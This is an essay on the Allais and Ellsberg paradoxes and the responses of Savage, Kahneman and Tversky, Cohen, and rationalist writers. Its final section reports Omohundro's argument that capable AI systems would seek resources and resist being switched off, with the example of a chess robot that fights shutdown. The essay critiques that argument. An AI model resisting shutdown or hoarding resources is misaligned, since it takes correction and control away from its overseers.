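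Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only for cases where the lottery common to both mixtures has the same value in every state of the world. They add an axiom that allows for hedging. Suppose a person is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow. If a fair coin decides which bet she gets, her chance of winning is exactly 1/3 however the 60 balls divide, because a lower chance on one colour means an equally higher chance on the other. Under the added axiom, the coin flip is at least as good to her as either bet alone. Under Savage's axioms it could not be better, since all three would have the same expected utility.

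The rule can look absurdly pessimistic. A person offered either $1 for certain or $1 million if the ball is black will take the dollar if her set includes the urn with no black balls, because the bet's worst-case expectation is then zero. Ellsberg had made much the same criticism in 1961, when he wrote that choosing on the worst case alone would ignore the evidence a person has about likelihoods.

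Defenders reply that the set need not contain every possibility that the evidence leaves open. If the person considers only urns with between 20 and 40 black balls, the million-dollar bet gives her at least a 22% chance of winning, and she will take it unless she is extraordinarily averse to risk. She still chooses I and IV, because the lowest chance of winning is 30 in 90 with I, against 20 in 90 with II, and 60 in 90 with IV, against 50 in 90 with III. Any range that includes numbers of black balls both below and above 30 gives the same result.

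Ellsberg's compromise rule is a case of the worst-case rule with a narrower set of probabilities. With ρ at 1/4, his person chooses as though the probability of black lay between 1/12 and 7/12. The reply therefore removes the absurdity but makes the set harder to interpret. A narrow set may mean that the person has good evidence or that she is not very cautious, and it may be impossible to tell which from her choices alone. The rule also gives little guidance on how cautious to be unless something independent fixes the set.

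Both theories support Allais's weak conclusion but not his strong one. A person whose r(p) equals p, or whose set contains a single distribution, maximizes expected utility and isn't irrational under either theory. Neither theory accounts for the other's example. When there are only two prizes, Buchak's rule always prefers the bet with the higher probability of winning, so with a single probability distribution it can't produce the choice of I and IV. When all the probabilities are known, as in Allais's gambles, the worst-case rule uses only one distribution and is the same as expected utility. Someone who chooses A and D from Allais's gambles, and I and IV from Ellsberg's, would need a rule that departs from expected utility in both ways.

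## Savage, Kahneman and Tversky: the axioms stand and people err

Savage chose A and D when Allais questioned him. He still found them attractive afterwards, but decided that choosing D had been a mistake. Savage (1972) explains how he changed his mind in a passage of *Foundations of Statistics* that dates from the first edition of 1954. That passage is the classic statement of the error reading, the view that people who violate expected utility theory err and that the theory still holds as a standard. Kahneman and Tversky reached a similar view of people in general in a different way.

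### Savage's ticket table

Savage put the prizes in dollars, at $500,000 and $2.5 million, and imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. Someone draws one ticket, and the gambles pay as follows:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

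The table keeps Allais's probabilities. D, for example, pays $2.5 million on ten tickets and nothing on the other 90.

If any ticket from 12 to 100 comes up, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D, so Savage considered only tickets 1 to 11. On those tickets A is identical to C, and B is identical to D, so both choices came down to whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2.5 million. He found that he would not, so he kept his preference for A over B and switched from D to C. He regarded that answer as purely a matter of taste, and a bolder person could choose B and D instead. He claimed "universality, or objectivity" only for the step that reduced both choices to the same question.

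Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct how the table changed Savage's mind. In Allais's wording, C leaves an 89% chance of winning nothing and D leaves a 90% chance, and the difference seems trivial. In the table, the extra percentage point is ticket 1, on which C pays $500,000 and D pays nothing. Savage had turned down B because of that same ticket. The difference between 0% and 1% looks larger than the one between 89% and 90%, and the table led him to compare 0% with 1% in both choices.

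Savage compared his mistake to that of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to order a radio with it, because the new total of $2,228.41 seems hardly any higher. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio.

Dietrich and his co-authors doubt that the comparison explains what the error was. Savage gives no reason to think that $93.85 looks too small beside the price of a car rather than too large on its own. They also find no mistake in his original preference for D, since he knew every prize and probability and was not acting against his own better judgment. They think he endorsed the second preference because he approved of the way of looking at the gambles that produced it, which was natural for someone who had built a theory out of states of the world. Another person could follow every step, notice that she now had two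 opposite preferences, and drop the new one.

But Savage also had an argument that did not depend on liking the table. His choice could not affect what he got on tickets 12 to 100, so anyone who still chooses D has to explain why those tickets should matter. Allais answered by appealing to security, so the table shows exactly where the two disagreed but does not settle who was right.

Savage accepted that other people's reflections might end differently from his. Anyone who still holds the conflicting preferences after thorough deliberation, he wrote, "must abandon, or modify, the principle", just as Bernoulli had to abandon the rule of maximizing average winnings. Mongin likens this procedure to reflective equilibrium, a method in moral philosophy of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they agree. Savage's change of mind is therefore evidence mainly about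 Savage. When Ellsberg last tested him on the urns, Savage was still violating his own axioms. If he would have stood by those choices after enough thought, his own rule required him to revise the sure-thing principle.

Savage was more relaxed about expected utility's failures as a description of behaviour. He admitted that many of its predictions are easy to refute, but replied that a crude theory of something as complicated as human behaviour can still be useful. He also warned against saving the theory by reinterpreting every exception, a danger Broome later pointed out. A pilot who risks his life in a stunt may be maximizing utility if he needs to impress his colleagues, but this defence of the theory is less convincing if the only explanation is that he needs to prove his courage to himself. Jallais, Pradier and Teira, in *Facts, Norms and Expected Utility Functions*, sum up Savage's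 position by saying that he treated a deviation as the breach of a rule, where a theorist interested in prediction would see an exception to a model.

### Samuelson and Raiffa

Samuelson at first opposed expected utility. In 1950, Heukelom recounts, he likened its supporters to the astronomers who kept adding epicycles to Ptolemy's system. The independence condition changed his mind, and he defended it in Paris and in an *Econometrica* article later in 1952.

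Samuelson's article added to his Paris argument by explaining why lotteries differ from baskets of goods. How much a person wants butter may depend on how much bread she has, because she eats them together. In a lottery decided by a coin flip, she gets either the prize for heads or the prize for tails, never both, so Samuelson saw no reason why one prize should affect how much she values the other. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that prizes complement each other as bread and butter do. But Allais held that the chances complement each other, and the person has all of them before the draw. Samuelson's point about prizes does not rule that out.

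Raiffa defended the theory against Allais in two books, and his best-known argument concerns Ellsberg's 90-ball urn. In a 1961 comment on Ellsberg's article, he offered two packages, each decided by a fair coin. The first gives bet I on heads and bet IV on tails. The second gives bet II on heads and bet III on tails. Someone who prefers I to II and IV to III gets a bet she likes better from the first package, however the coin lands, so it seems that she should prefer that package. But the two packages give her the same chances:

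| Ball drawn | I on heads, IV on tails | II on heads, III on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 on heads | $100 on tails |
| Black | $100 on tails | $100 on heads |
| Yellow | $100 on tails | $100 on tails |

Each package pays $100 with probability one half, whatever the colour of the ball. Raiffa concluded that the preferences for I and IV cannot both be right.

A person who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule can say where she would reject Raiffa's argument. The worst-case values of II and III are 0 and 1/3, which average 1/6. Combined by a coin toss, the two bets are worth 1/2, because each hedges the other. She is therefore indifferent between the packages before the toss, even though she will prefer I to II, or IV to III, once the coin has landed. Raiffa's argument works against anyone who applies Samuelson's principle to bets with unknown odds, and so thinks that an option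 must be better beforehand if it will turn out better however the coin falls.

Raiffa also answered the complaint that people don't behave as the theory requires. If they did, he wrote, the theory would describe them better but matter less as a norm, since nobody needs to teach people what comes naturally.

### Does the table change the problem?

Allais stated only probabilities. He did not say which tickets carried which prizes, and Savage had to supply that. The economist Ole Hagen pointed out in 1972 that other tables fit Allais's numbers equally well. For instance, the ten tickets on which D wins could be the last ten:

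| Gamble | Tickets 1–11 | Tickets 12–90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | as before | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | as before | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $0 | $2,500,000 |

Savage's method no longer works. He can still ignore tickets 12 to 90, but the choice between A and B then looks quite different from the choice between C and D. Mongin takes up Hagen's point and says that Savage picked a convenient special case, "either strategically or inadvertently". Mongin makes the same charge against Samuelson, who assumed that the two lotteries being compared depend on the same event. He argues that both men added states of the world and so replaced Allais's problem with one that is easier to answer.

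Savage can repair the argument by also assuming that the value of a gamble depends only on the probabilities of its prizes, not on which tickets carry them. C and D then each have the same value in both tables, so a person who prefers C in Savage's table must also prefer it in Hagen's. Dietrich and colleagues observe that Savage took this assumption for granted when he treated his table as a version of Allais's gambles. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) calls it the reduction principle and suggests that the dispute between the two men could focus on it and on transitivity instead of independence.

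Some theorists reject the assumption. In Loomes and Sugden's regret theory, a person who wins nothing cares what the other gamble would have paid on the same ticket, so the arrangement of the prizes matters to her. Allais endorsed Hagen's analysis in 1979, but he could not easily reject the assumption because he too judged a gamble by the probabilities of its prizes. Mongin's objection therefore shows that the table depends on a hidden premise, but Allais largely shared that premise. He mainly objects to ignoring the tickets on which both gambles pay the same.

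The layout alone does not make people consistent, either. In 1968, the decision theorist Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives a version of the problem with an urn of 100 balls, arranged much like Savage's tickets. According to Mongin, about 40% of them still made the Allais choices at first.

### Heuristics and biases

Kahneman and Tversky studied judgments of probability before they studied gambles. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (*Science*, 1974), they proposed that people estimate probabilities and quantities with a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which usually work well but produce predictable errors, or biases. People judge how likely it is that something belongs to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member (representativeness). They judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (availability), and they adjust too little from the number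 they start with (anchoring).

One of the questions was which of two hospitals records more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys, the larger with about 45 births a day or the smaller with about 15. Of 95 students, 53 said about the same, and the rest divided equally between the two hospitals. The right answer is the smaller one, because small samples vary more. It has such days about 15% of the time, and the larger hospital about 7%. In another experiment, subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% when it had stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

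The standard in these studies came from probability theory and statistics, and hardly anyone would dispute it in the hospital case. Kahneman and Tversky even thought Savage's kind of consistency was too weak a standard for a person's beliefs. A gambler who thinks tails is due after a run of heads may have coherent betting odds that conflict with what he knows about coins.

The hospital question has a correct answer that anyone can check by counting births, but Allais's questions do not, because they are about what a person prefers. Kahneman and Tversky found errors in people's estimates, which makes it more plausible that people also err when choosing between gambles, but does not show that choosing A and D is an error.

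### The certainty effect

In *Prospect Theory* (*Econometrica*, 1979), Kahneman and Tversky gave 72 people a version of Allais's problem. The first choice was between 2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. In the first, 82% chose the certain 2,400, and in the second, 83% chose the 33% chance of 2,500. Sixty-one percent made both of these choices, which together violate expected utility theory.

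These prizes isolate the attraction of certainty better than Allais's did, because nobody is risking a fortune and the larger prize is only 4% higher. In each pair, the riskier option lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point. Most people refused to accept that reduction when it was from 100% to 99%, but accepted it when it was from 34% to 33%.

Kahneman and Tversky called this the certainty effect, meaning that people overweight certain outcomes relative to merely probable ones. The word "overweight" implies that the probability itself is the right weight. Mongin complains that they never defined the effect exactly. He adds that MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson, who varied the gambles systematically in a study also published in 1979, still found violations when neither option was certain.

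Choices about losses cast some doubt on Allais's explanation. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between losing $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing $4,000, 92% took the gamble, although its average loss was larger. When the same sums were gains, 80% took the certain $3,000. If people chose certainty out of prudence, they should also have accepted the certain loss, since it protected them from a larger one. Certainty seems to make gains more attractive and losses harder to accept. Allais could reply that he was defending very prudent people, not the average subject. But then the fact that most people chose A and D is poor evidence that those choices express the prudence he admired.

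### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky explained these results with a theory of choice in two stages. A person first edits the options, for instance by simplifying them, by cancelling parts they share and by setting the point from which she counts gains and losses. She then evaluates what is left. For a gamble that pays x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing, the basic formula is

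V = π(p)·v(x) + π(q)·v(y).

The value function v replaces the utility function of expected utility theory. It applies to gains and losses from the reference point, whereas utility usually applies to a person's total wealth. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe it as concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains. Each additional dollar gained or lost therefore matters less than the one before, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

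The weighting function π replaces probabilities with decision weights, and it is what produces the Allais pattern. Preferring the certain 2,400 means that

v(2,400) > π(0.66)·v(2,400) + π(0.33)·v(2,500),

or, after subtracting,

[1 − π(0.66)]·v(2,400) > π(0.33)·v(2,500).

Preferring the 33% chance of 2,500 in the other pair means that

π(0.33)·v(2,500) > π(0.34)·v(2,400).

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by v(2,400) gives 1 − π(0.66) > π(0.34), so the decision weights of 66% and 34% must add up to less than one. Kahneman and Tversky called this subcertainty. They suggested it should be stronger when probabilities are vague, because Ellsberg's results imply that vagueness lowers decision weights. That would explain why people avoid the bets with unknown odds.

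Because the original formula weighted each probability separately, it could give a higher value to a gamble that was plainly worse, and Kahneman and Tversky relied on the editing stage to remove such options. Their 1992 version avoids the problem by weighting the chance of getting each outcome or better. With their median estimates for gains, certainty has a weight of 1, a 99% chance has a weight of about 0.91, and chances of 34% and 33% have weights of about 0.339 and 0.334. Dropping from 100% to 99% therefore lowers the weight by about 0.09, while dropping from 34% to 33% lowers it by about 0.005. If the value of 2,400 is set at 1, the certain prize is worth 1 and its alternative about 0.92, while the 33% chance of 2,500 is worth about 0.346 and the 34% chance of 2,400 about 0.339.

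For gains, this is the same formula as Buchak's, with the weighting function in place of her r. But Kahneman and Tversky offered it only as a description, so how well it fits people's choices doesn't help us decide whether those choices are mistaken.

Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that the departures from expected utility theory "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences", such as inconsistencies and violations of dominance. They added that people normally correct these departures when they notice them, but often have no chance to notice. Dietrich and his colleagues note that this closely resembles Savage's account, except that Savage described the reasoning by which he corrected himself and Kahneman and Tversky described none. The claim that people would correct themselves is also a prediction about behavior, and Tversky's own 1974 experiment with Paul Slovic had given it little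 support.

### The division of labour

Mongin sees the 1979 article as a break with earlier work. In the previous decade, MacCrimmon, Slovic, Tversky and others had asked subjects for their reasons as well as their choices, hoping to learn whether the axioms deserved to be norms. Kahneman and Tversky dropped that question. Mongin agrees with the historian of economics Wade Hands, who goes further and argues that the two psychologists, besides specializing in describing behaviour, left normative questions to expected utility theorists. Hands calls this a "normative turn".

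The claim fits the 1979 article, which treats the axioms as rules that people want to follow and offers no argument for them. This suited both economists, who could keep their theory as a standard, and psychologists, who could measure departures from it. But it also meant that Allais's gambles became famous as a demonstration of bias without anyone having answered his argument that the choices people made in them were rational.

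Hands's description fits less well elsewhere. Dietrich and colleagues point out that Kahneman sometimes resisted calling such anomalies errors. In 1986, he and Tversky also argued directly about norms.

### Framing effects and the 1986 argument

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) ranks the assumptions behind expected utility theory by how hard they are to reject as norms. Cancellation, Tversky and Kahneman's name for the idea behind independence and the sure-thing principle, is the easiest to question, followed by transitivity. Dominance and invariance are more basic. Invariance requires that two descriptions of the same choice lead to the same preference.

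People violate invariance in simple cases. Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read that of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 live through the treatment, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years, and that the figures for radiation are 100, 77 and 22. The other group read the same statistics as deaths, so that 10 patients die during treatment with surgery and none with radiation. In the first group 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second. The wording affected physicians as much as patients.

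Dominance fails when people can't easily see that it applies. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together:

- a certain gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Seventy-three percent of respondents took the certain gain and the risky loss, and only 3% took the opposite pair. Added together, the popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to another group, everyone chose the better one.

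Kahneman and Tversky argue that no theory can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate. An adequate norm must include invariance and dominance, but people regularly violate both, so an accurate description must allow for the violations. This argument was aimed partly at economists who hoped that dropping independence would give them a theory that was both rational and true of real people.

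The argument is sound, but it does not show that choosing A and D is irrational. Its premises do not include cancellation, the one assumption that the Allais pattern violates, and Kahneman and Tversky conceded that cancellation was the assumption most open to challenge. Allais insisted on dominance, so he could accept their whole argument and still hold that a rational person may choose A and D.

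Framing effects look more like mistakes than the choice of A and D does. A person who prefers surgery under one description and radiation under the other cannot point to any difference between the treatments that would justify the switch, whereas someone who chooses A and D can point to the guarantee that A offers and C lacks, whether or not it is a good reason. The people who took the certain $240 and the risky loss also ended up $10 worse off in every case than if they had taken the options they rejected, and they accepted this standard, dominance, when they could see that it applied. With A and D, neither rejected gamble dominates the one chosen.

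One result brings the two phenomena closer together. In the 1979 article, Kahneman and Tversky described a game with a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with no prize. Players who got past that stage would receive either $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, but they had to choose between these before the game began. Of 141 people, 78% chose the $3,000. Over the whole game, the options are a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. When the question used those figures, only 35% preferred the $3,000. The common-ratio pattern therefore depends on how the choice is described, much as the preference for surgery does. A person might defend her choices by saying that she cares about the stages in which chance operates, but Allais's defence was different, because he thought that she should judge the whole set of chances at once.

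### Cohen's objection

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen denied that experiments of this kind could show people to be irrational. He argued that philosophers and statisticians arrive at the norms of reasoning by collecting ordinary people's intuitions about particular cases and working these into a system. The same intuitions are the evidence for what Cohen called people's competence, by analogy with a speaker's knowledge of grammar. He concluded that the norms and the account of competence cannot conflict, because both rest on the same intuitions.

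Cohen accepted that people give wrong answers. They may fall for a cognitive illusion, much like an optical one, or they may lack training in statistics, but in his view neither shows a fault in their underlying competence. In other cases, he thought the experimenters had applied the wrong norm, a complaint Gerd Gigerenzer later developed much further.

One of Cohen's examples was the cab problem. In a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue, a cab hits someone at night. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time reports that it was blue. Most people put the probability that it was blue at about 80%. According to Bayes's theorem, it is 41%. In 100 such accidents, the witness would report blue for 12 of the 15 blue cabs and 17 of the 85 green ones, so only 12 of the 29 reports of blue would be correct. Cohen defended the popular answer, arguing that the mix of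 cabs in the city has no causal bearing on this accident. The defence is weak if cabs of both colours are equally prone to accidents, because anyone who was 80% confident in such reports would be wrong far more often than she expected.

Kahneman replied that Cohen had left room for only two kinds of error, pardonable ones by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had made a more damaging objection in a 1980 article. They argued that many people accept the gambler's fallacy and would still accept it after reflection. On an account like Cohen's, the fallacy would then be a valid principle for those people, which is absurd. A person's reasoning can therefore be bad even when her principles agree with her intuitions.

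Cohen's objection does little to defend framing effects. Most people agree, once they see it, that 90 survivors and 10 deaths in 100 are the same result, so by their own intuitions it is a mistake to switch preferences between the two descriptions. The objection fits the Allais pattern better, where it comes close to Savage's rule that a person who keeps her preferences after thorough deliberation must give up the principle. Stich and Nisbett's reply applies here too, since someone might persist in choosing A and D as stubbornly as a gambler persists in betting on tails after a run of heads. But the gambler can learn from records of past tosses that the run makes tails no likelier, while nobody could learn from past draws that a person ought to prefer C to D.

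## Rationalist and AI risk writers: a capable AI would not share the error

In three posts on Overcoming Bias in January 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about human rationality and the dangers of AI, argued that a person who prefers both A and D has incoherent preferences that turn her into a money pump. Four months earlier, Steve Omohundro, whose company was working on self-improving AI, had told a conference that such systems would find and remove their own irrationalities. If both men were right, a sufficiently capable AI would not make the choices that many of Allais's subjects made.

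### Yudkowsky's reading of Allais

Yudkowsky changed Allais's numbers to simplify the arithmetic. In his version, a person chooses between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000, and then between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. Most people, he wrote, prefer the certain $24,000 in the first choice and the 33% chance of $27,000 in the second. But the second choice is equivalent to a 34% chance of facing the first, because 34% of 33/34 is 33%.

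Both chances of winning shrink by the same factor, so this is a version of Allais's common-ratio example, and no utility function fits both preferences. Yudkowsky also wrote that a majority of subjects express both. Experiments have not consistently found this, but his argument doesn't depend on a majority, because if the two preferences conflict, they do so in anyone who holds them.

Yudkowsky wrote that Allais initially defended his subjects and thought he had exposed a flaw in the conventional idea of utility, but that the flaw was in human psychology. He partly excused Allais because this was in 1953, two decades before research on heuristics and biases got going.

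This is unfair to Allais. He defended the choices by appealing to security and complementarity, and never inferred that they were rational merely because people made them. He sent his questionnaire to people he already considered rational, and he was still defending the choices in his 1988 Nobel lecture. Savage had called the choices a mistake in 1954, before the psychologists did.

Yudkowsky also argued that an intuition is direct evidence only of how the human mind works. It can tell us something about rationality, but only after we have considered what produces it. Taking the certain $24,000 feels wiser, and he called treating that feeling as the perception of a fact "naive philosophical realism". Hanson agreed in the comments and added that strong intuitions often conflict in ways that aren't obvious.

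Cohen had held nearly the opposite, that the norms of reasoning come from people's intuitions. Yudkowsky's view fits the gambler's fallacy better, but it applies equally to the intuitions that support independence. Savage gave up his preference for D because it seemed obvious to him that tickets on which both gambles pay the same should not matter, which is also an intuition. So Yudkowsky needed to support independence with something other than its intuitive appeal.

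He argued that "there is always a price for leaving the Bayesian Way". He described a game in which someone with Allais's preferences pays a penny to swap one gamble for another and then, after a die roll, a second penny to swap back. Kahneman and Tversky had not offered as much, but whether his game works on everyone who makes Allais's choices depends on how they plan ahead.

### The value of certainty

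Many readers replied that certainty is worth something in itself. One of them gave it a term of its own, a bonus, c, that comes only with the guaranteed prize. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, preferring that prize then means that

u(24,000) + c > (33/34)·u(27,000).

If utility equals money, any bonus above about $2,206 makes the guaranteed prize better than its alternative. The 33% chance of $27,000 is still better than the 34% chance of $24,000, so the two preferences no longer contradict each other.

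Yudkowsky (2008) objected in *Zut Allais!* that a utility function cannot take a probability of 1 as an input. A reader pointed out that the bonus could stand for the feeling of being certain, which is part of an outcome. But Yudkowsky had also restated the problem with 24,000 lives in place of $24,000. In that version, someone gives up two lives to move the switch and then move it back, and gains only a more comfortable state of mind.

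The reader who had proposed the bonus saw another problem with it. If people make the same choices however large the prizes are, the bonus must grow with the prizes, without limit. For prizes of $24 million and $27 million, it must exceed $2.2 million. Few people would pay that much for the feeling of certainty, and nobody would give up their life for it.

This is a good objection to treating certainty as a feeling, but Allais and Buchak don't treat it as one. In Buchak's formula, a small loss of probability near certainty lowers a gamble's value by a fraction of what is at stake, so the reduction grows with the prize.

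In his third post, *Allais Malaise*, Yudkowsky conceded that people who care most about feeling good about a decision should choose whatever feels good, though he added that running around in circles might feel good too. People who care more about winning, he argued, should use decision theory. This leaves out the person Allais had in mind, who wants the money, expects no special feeling, and still thinks a guarantee is worth more than expected utility theory allows.

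Yudkowsky also gave an example in which the preference for certainty depends on the description. People usually take $400 for certain over an 80% chance of $500 and a 20% chance of $300. But if they first imagine being $500 richer and then choose between a certain loss of $100 and a 20% chance of losing $200, they usually gamble. The final sums and their probabilities are the same in both cases. Like Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with losses, this suggests that most people are not consistently prudent. The example is not an argument against someone who would take the safe option under both descriptions.

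Yudkowsky was stricter than Savage, who had allowed that a person might deliberate thoroughly and still reject the principle. He wrote that experimental subjects "tend to defend incoherent preferences even when they're really silly", so their persistence proves little. Stich and Nisbett had said much the same about the gambler's fallacy. The drawback of this position is that hardly anything a violator says in defence of her preferences can count as evidence for them. The case against her then depends almost entirely on showing that her choices leave her worse off.

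Yudkowsky stressed that neither choice is irrational on its own. A person who needs $24,000 for a lifesaving operation should take the better chance of getting it in both pairs, and a millionaire should try for the $27,000 in both. In another of his examples, someone dying of thirst has $1. She can pay 90 cents for a drink from a machine that always works or 75 cents for one from a machine that works 99% of the time. She should pay the extra 15 cents for the machine that always works, and she should also pay it to raise her chance of a drink from 74% to 75%.

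A reader noticed a small flaw in the thirst example. The person can spend the 15 cents she saves only if she survives, so saving them is worth slightly more when the cheap machine works 99% of the time than when it works 74%. An expected utility maximizer would therefore be a little less willing to pay for the last percentage point than for an earlier one, which is the reverse of what Allais's subjects do.

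Another reader recalled that Yudkowsky had written that the step from 99% to certainty is far larger than the step from 48% to 49%. Yudkowsky replied that the right measure depends on its purpose. He said that the log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are the right measure of how much evidence it takes to move from one probability to another, and that certainty is infinitely far away on that scale.

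One should measure what a change in probability is worth in a choice by how much of another change makes up for it. Suppose one percentage point of probability moves from winning $24,000 to winning nothing. If utility equals money, eight points must move from $24,000 to $27,000 to compensate, because $24,000 is eight times the $3,000 difference between the prizes. Yudkowsky claims that the answer is eight whether the lost point lowers the chance of winning from 100% to 99% or from 34% to 33%.

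Allais and Buchak would both deny this. Yudkowsky defends it by arguing that anyone who measures the distances differently will change her preferences when she learns the result of a die roll, which lets someone take her pennies. His answer to the readers who valued certainty therefore depends on the penny game.

### Advance planning

Yudkowsky made his most important concession in a comment on *Allais Malaise*. A reader, Don Geddis, had pointed out that investors demand a higher average return for accepting more volatility. Yudkowsky agreed that people have good reasons to dislike volatility. Each extra dollar is usually worth less than the last, and someone who loses everything can no longer invest. A person can also prepare for an event she knows is coming. If she is certain to receive $24,000 in five years, she can borrow $18,000 now and count on paying it back.

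He thought this could produce the Allais pattern if the prize is far enough in the future and being certain of it allows preparations that a chance of it does not. He called it "by far the strongest argument" he could think of for a normative reading of the paradox, and did not remember hearing anyone make it before.

Suppose someone's utility equals money, and being able to borrow against the prize is worth $3,000 to her. The certain $24,000 is then worth $27,000 to her, more than the gamble's average of $26,206. She can't safely borrow against a 34% chance of $24,000, so that chance is still worth $8,160, less than the $8,910 for a 33% chance of $27,000. She therefore makes the pair of choices Yudkowsky called incoherent while maximizing expected utility. The calculation is the same as with a bonus for certainty, but the bonus now comes from something she can do with the money. This bonus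 also passes Broome's test, because having had the use of a loan for five years is a good reason to count two outcomes as different.

Geddis asked whether this was enough to resolve the original paradox. It isn't, because it works only if she remains uncertain until close to the payout. If the draw takes place at once, a person who wins on the 34% chance can borrow against her prize too. Allais also defended the choices without appealing to loans. But the argument does suggest that the habit of paying for certainty may come from ordinary life, where people make plans around firm promises. Another reader remarked that a broken guarantee is clear evidence of cheating, while losing on a 90% chance is only weak evidence of it. People may carry this useful habit into gambles where it no longer helps them.

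### Self-improving systems

Behavioural economists found that expected utility theory describes people badly. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, predicted that it would describe AIs much better. He saw no reason why an AI that had evolved in some complicated way should obey a list of conditions drawn up by economists, so he did not want to start from the axioms. He thought it a much stronger argument to show that breaking them leaves an agent worse off.

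Omohundro reasoned that anything a system does uses space, time, matter and energy. He called it a vulnerability when a system's preferences lead it to use up these resources with no benefit by its own standards. In his example, someone who prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in a circle and waste fuel. He also described a male bird that mistook its reflection in his car's bumper for a rival, flew at it for hours, and came back every day for a month.

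If such bumpers had been common while the species was evolving, birds that ignored them would have left more offspring. Evolution corrects only the weaknesses that matter in situations an animal meets. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) added that economic competition has a similar limit, since rivals can exploit only the weaknesses they have found. A self-improving AI could examine its own design for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet, and would have an incentive to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

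Omohundro drew on a theorem that a system without any such vulnerabilities must behave like an expected utility maximizer, with a single utility function and a single set of probabilities. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he concluded that self-improving systems converge on this design, whether they began as neural networks, theorem provers or something else. He then argued that a maximizer would try to keep running and acquire more resources, because both help it achieve almost any goal. This is the behaviour that worries writers on AI risk. In his example, even a chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, unless its designers had been very careful.

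Allais's and Ellsberg's gambles belong to the two kinds of choice Omohundro considered most important, those with known odds, like roulette, and those with unknown odds, like a horse race. He said irrational preferences in these cases expose a system to sets of bets that lose money however things turn out. But his vivid examples concern other failings, such as driving in circles, where the waste is much easier to see. Someone who takes $24,000 for certain, or who chooses bets I and IV on Ellsberg's urn, has not obviously thrown anything away.

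Another of Omohundro's claims weakens the prediction. He held that an AI will protect its goals, because a future version of it with different goals would act badly by its present standards. Suppose an AI cares about a secure minimum, as Buchak's prudent person does. The AI has a reason to remove this concern if it is a defect in how the AI pursues its goals, but if it is part of what the AI wants, Omohundro's own reasoning implies that the AI will preserve it. He could reply that the AI will see how much it loses by having the concern, but then his prediction depends on the same claim about losses as Yudkowsky's penny game does.

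Omohundro did not expect any system to be perfectly rational. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he treated irrationalities as "opportunities for self-improvement" and expected an AI to become more rational as it acquired more resources. Violations of the axioms should therefore become rarer as systems become more capable, and researchers can test this prediction. The theorem does not guarantee this trend, and *AI prediction case study 5* objects that being vulnerable to exploitation does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer.

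### Agents that appear coherent

Yudkowsky later gave a version of the argument that doesn't require an AI to redesign itself. He again used Allais as an example, in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. Half of the subjects choose between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million. The other half choose between a 10% chance of $1 million and a 9% chance of $5 million. If most people in the first group take the certain million and most in the second take the 9% chance, some people must have both preferences, although nobody has faced both choices. If the majorities were 70% and 60%, at least 30% of people would have both.

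He argued that preferences like these lead to wasteful behaviour, such as paying a penny to move a switch and another to move it back. Any process powerful enough to produce a very capable agent should tend to eliminate such obvious waste. The agent may notice the waste and change itself, its programmers may correct it, or training may favour versions of the agent that avoid it. This doesn't require anyone to know a theorem about rationality, as long as something penalizes the loss.

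Yudkowsky's conclusion is more modest than Omohundro's. No agent with limited computing power can be perfectly coherent, and Yudkowsky gave an example from mathematics. A statement A can't be less probable than A and B together. But if B is a useful step in proving A, an agent asked about A alone may give it a lower probability than it later gives to A and B, because the mention of B helped it see the proof. Yudkowsky predicted that people won't be able to say in advance which large incoherences a highly optimized agent will show, because the agent can find and remove any violation simple enough for people to foresee.

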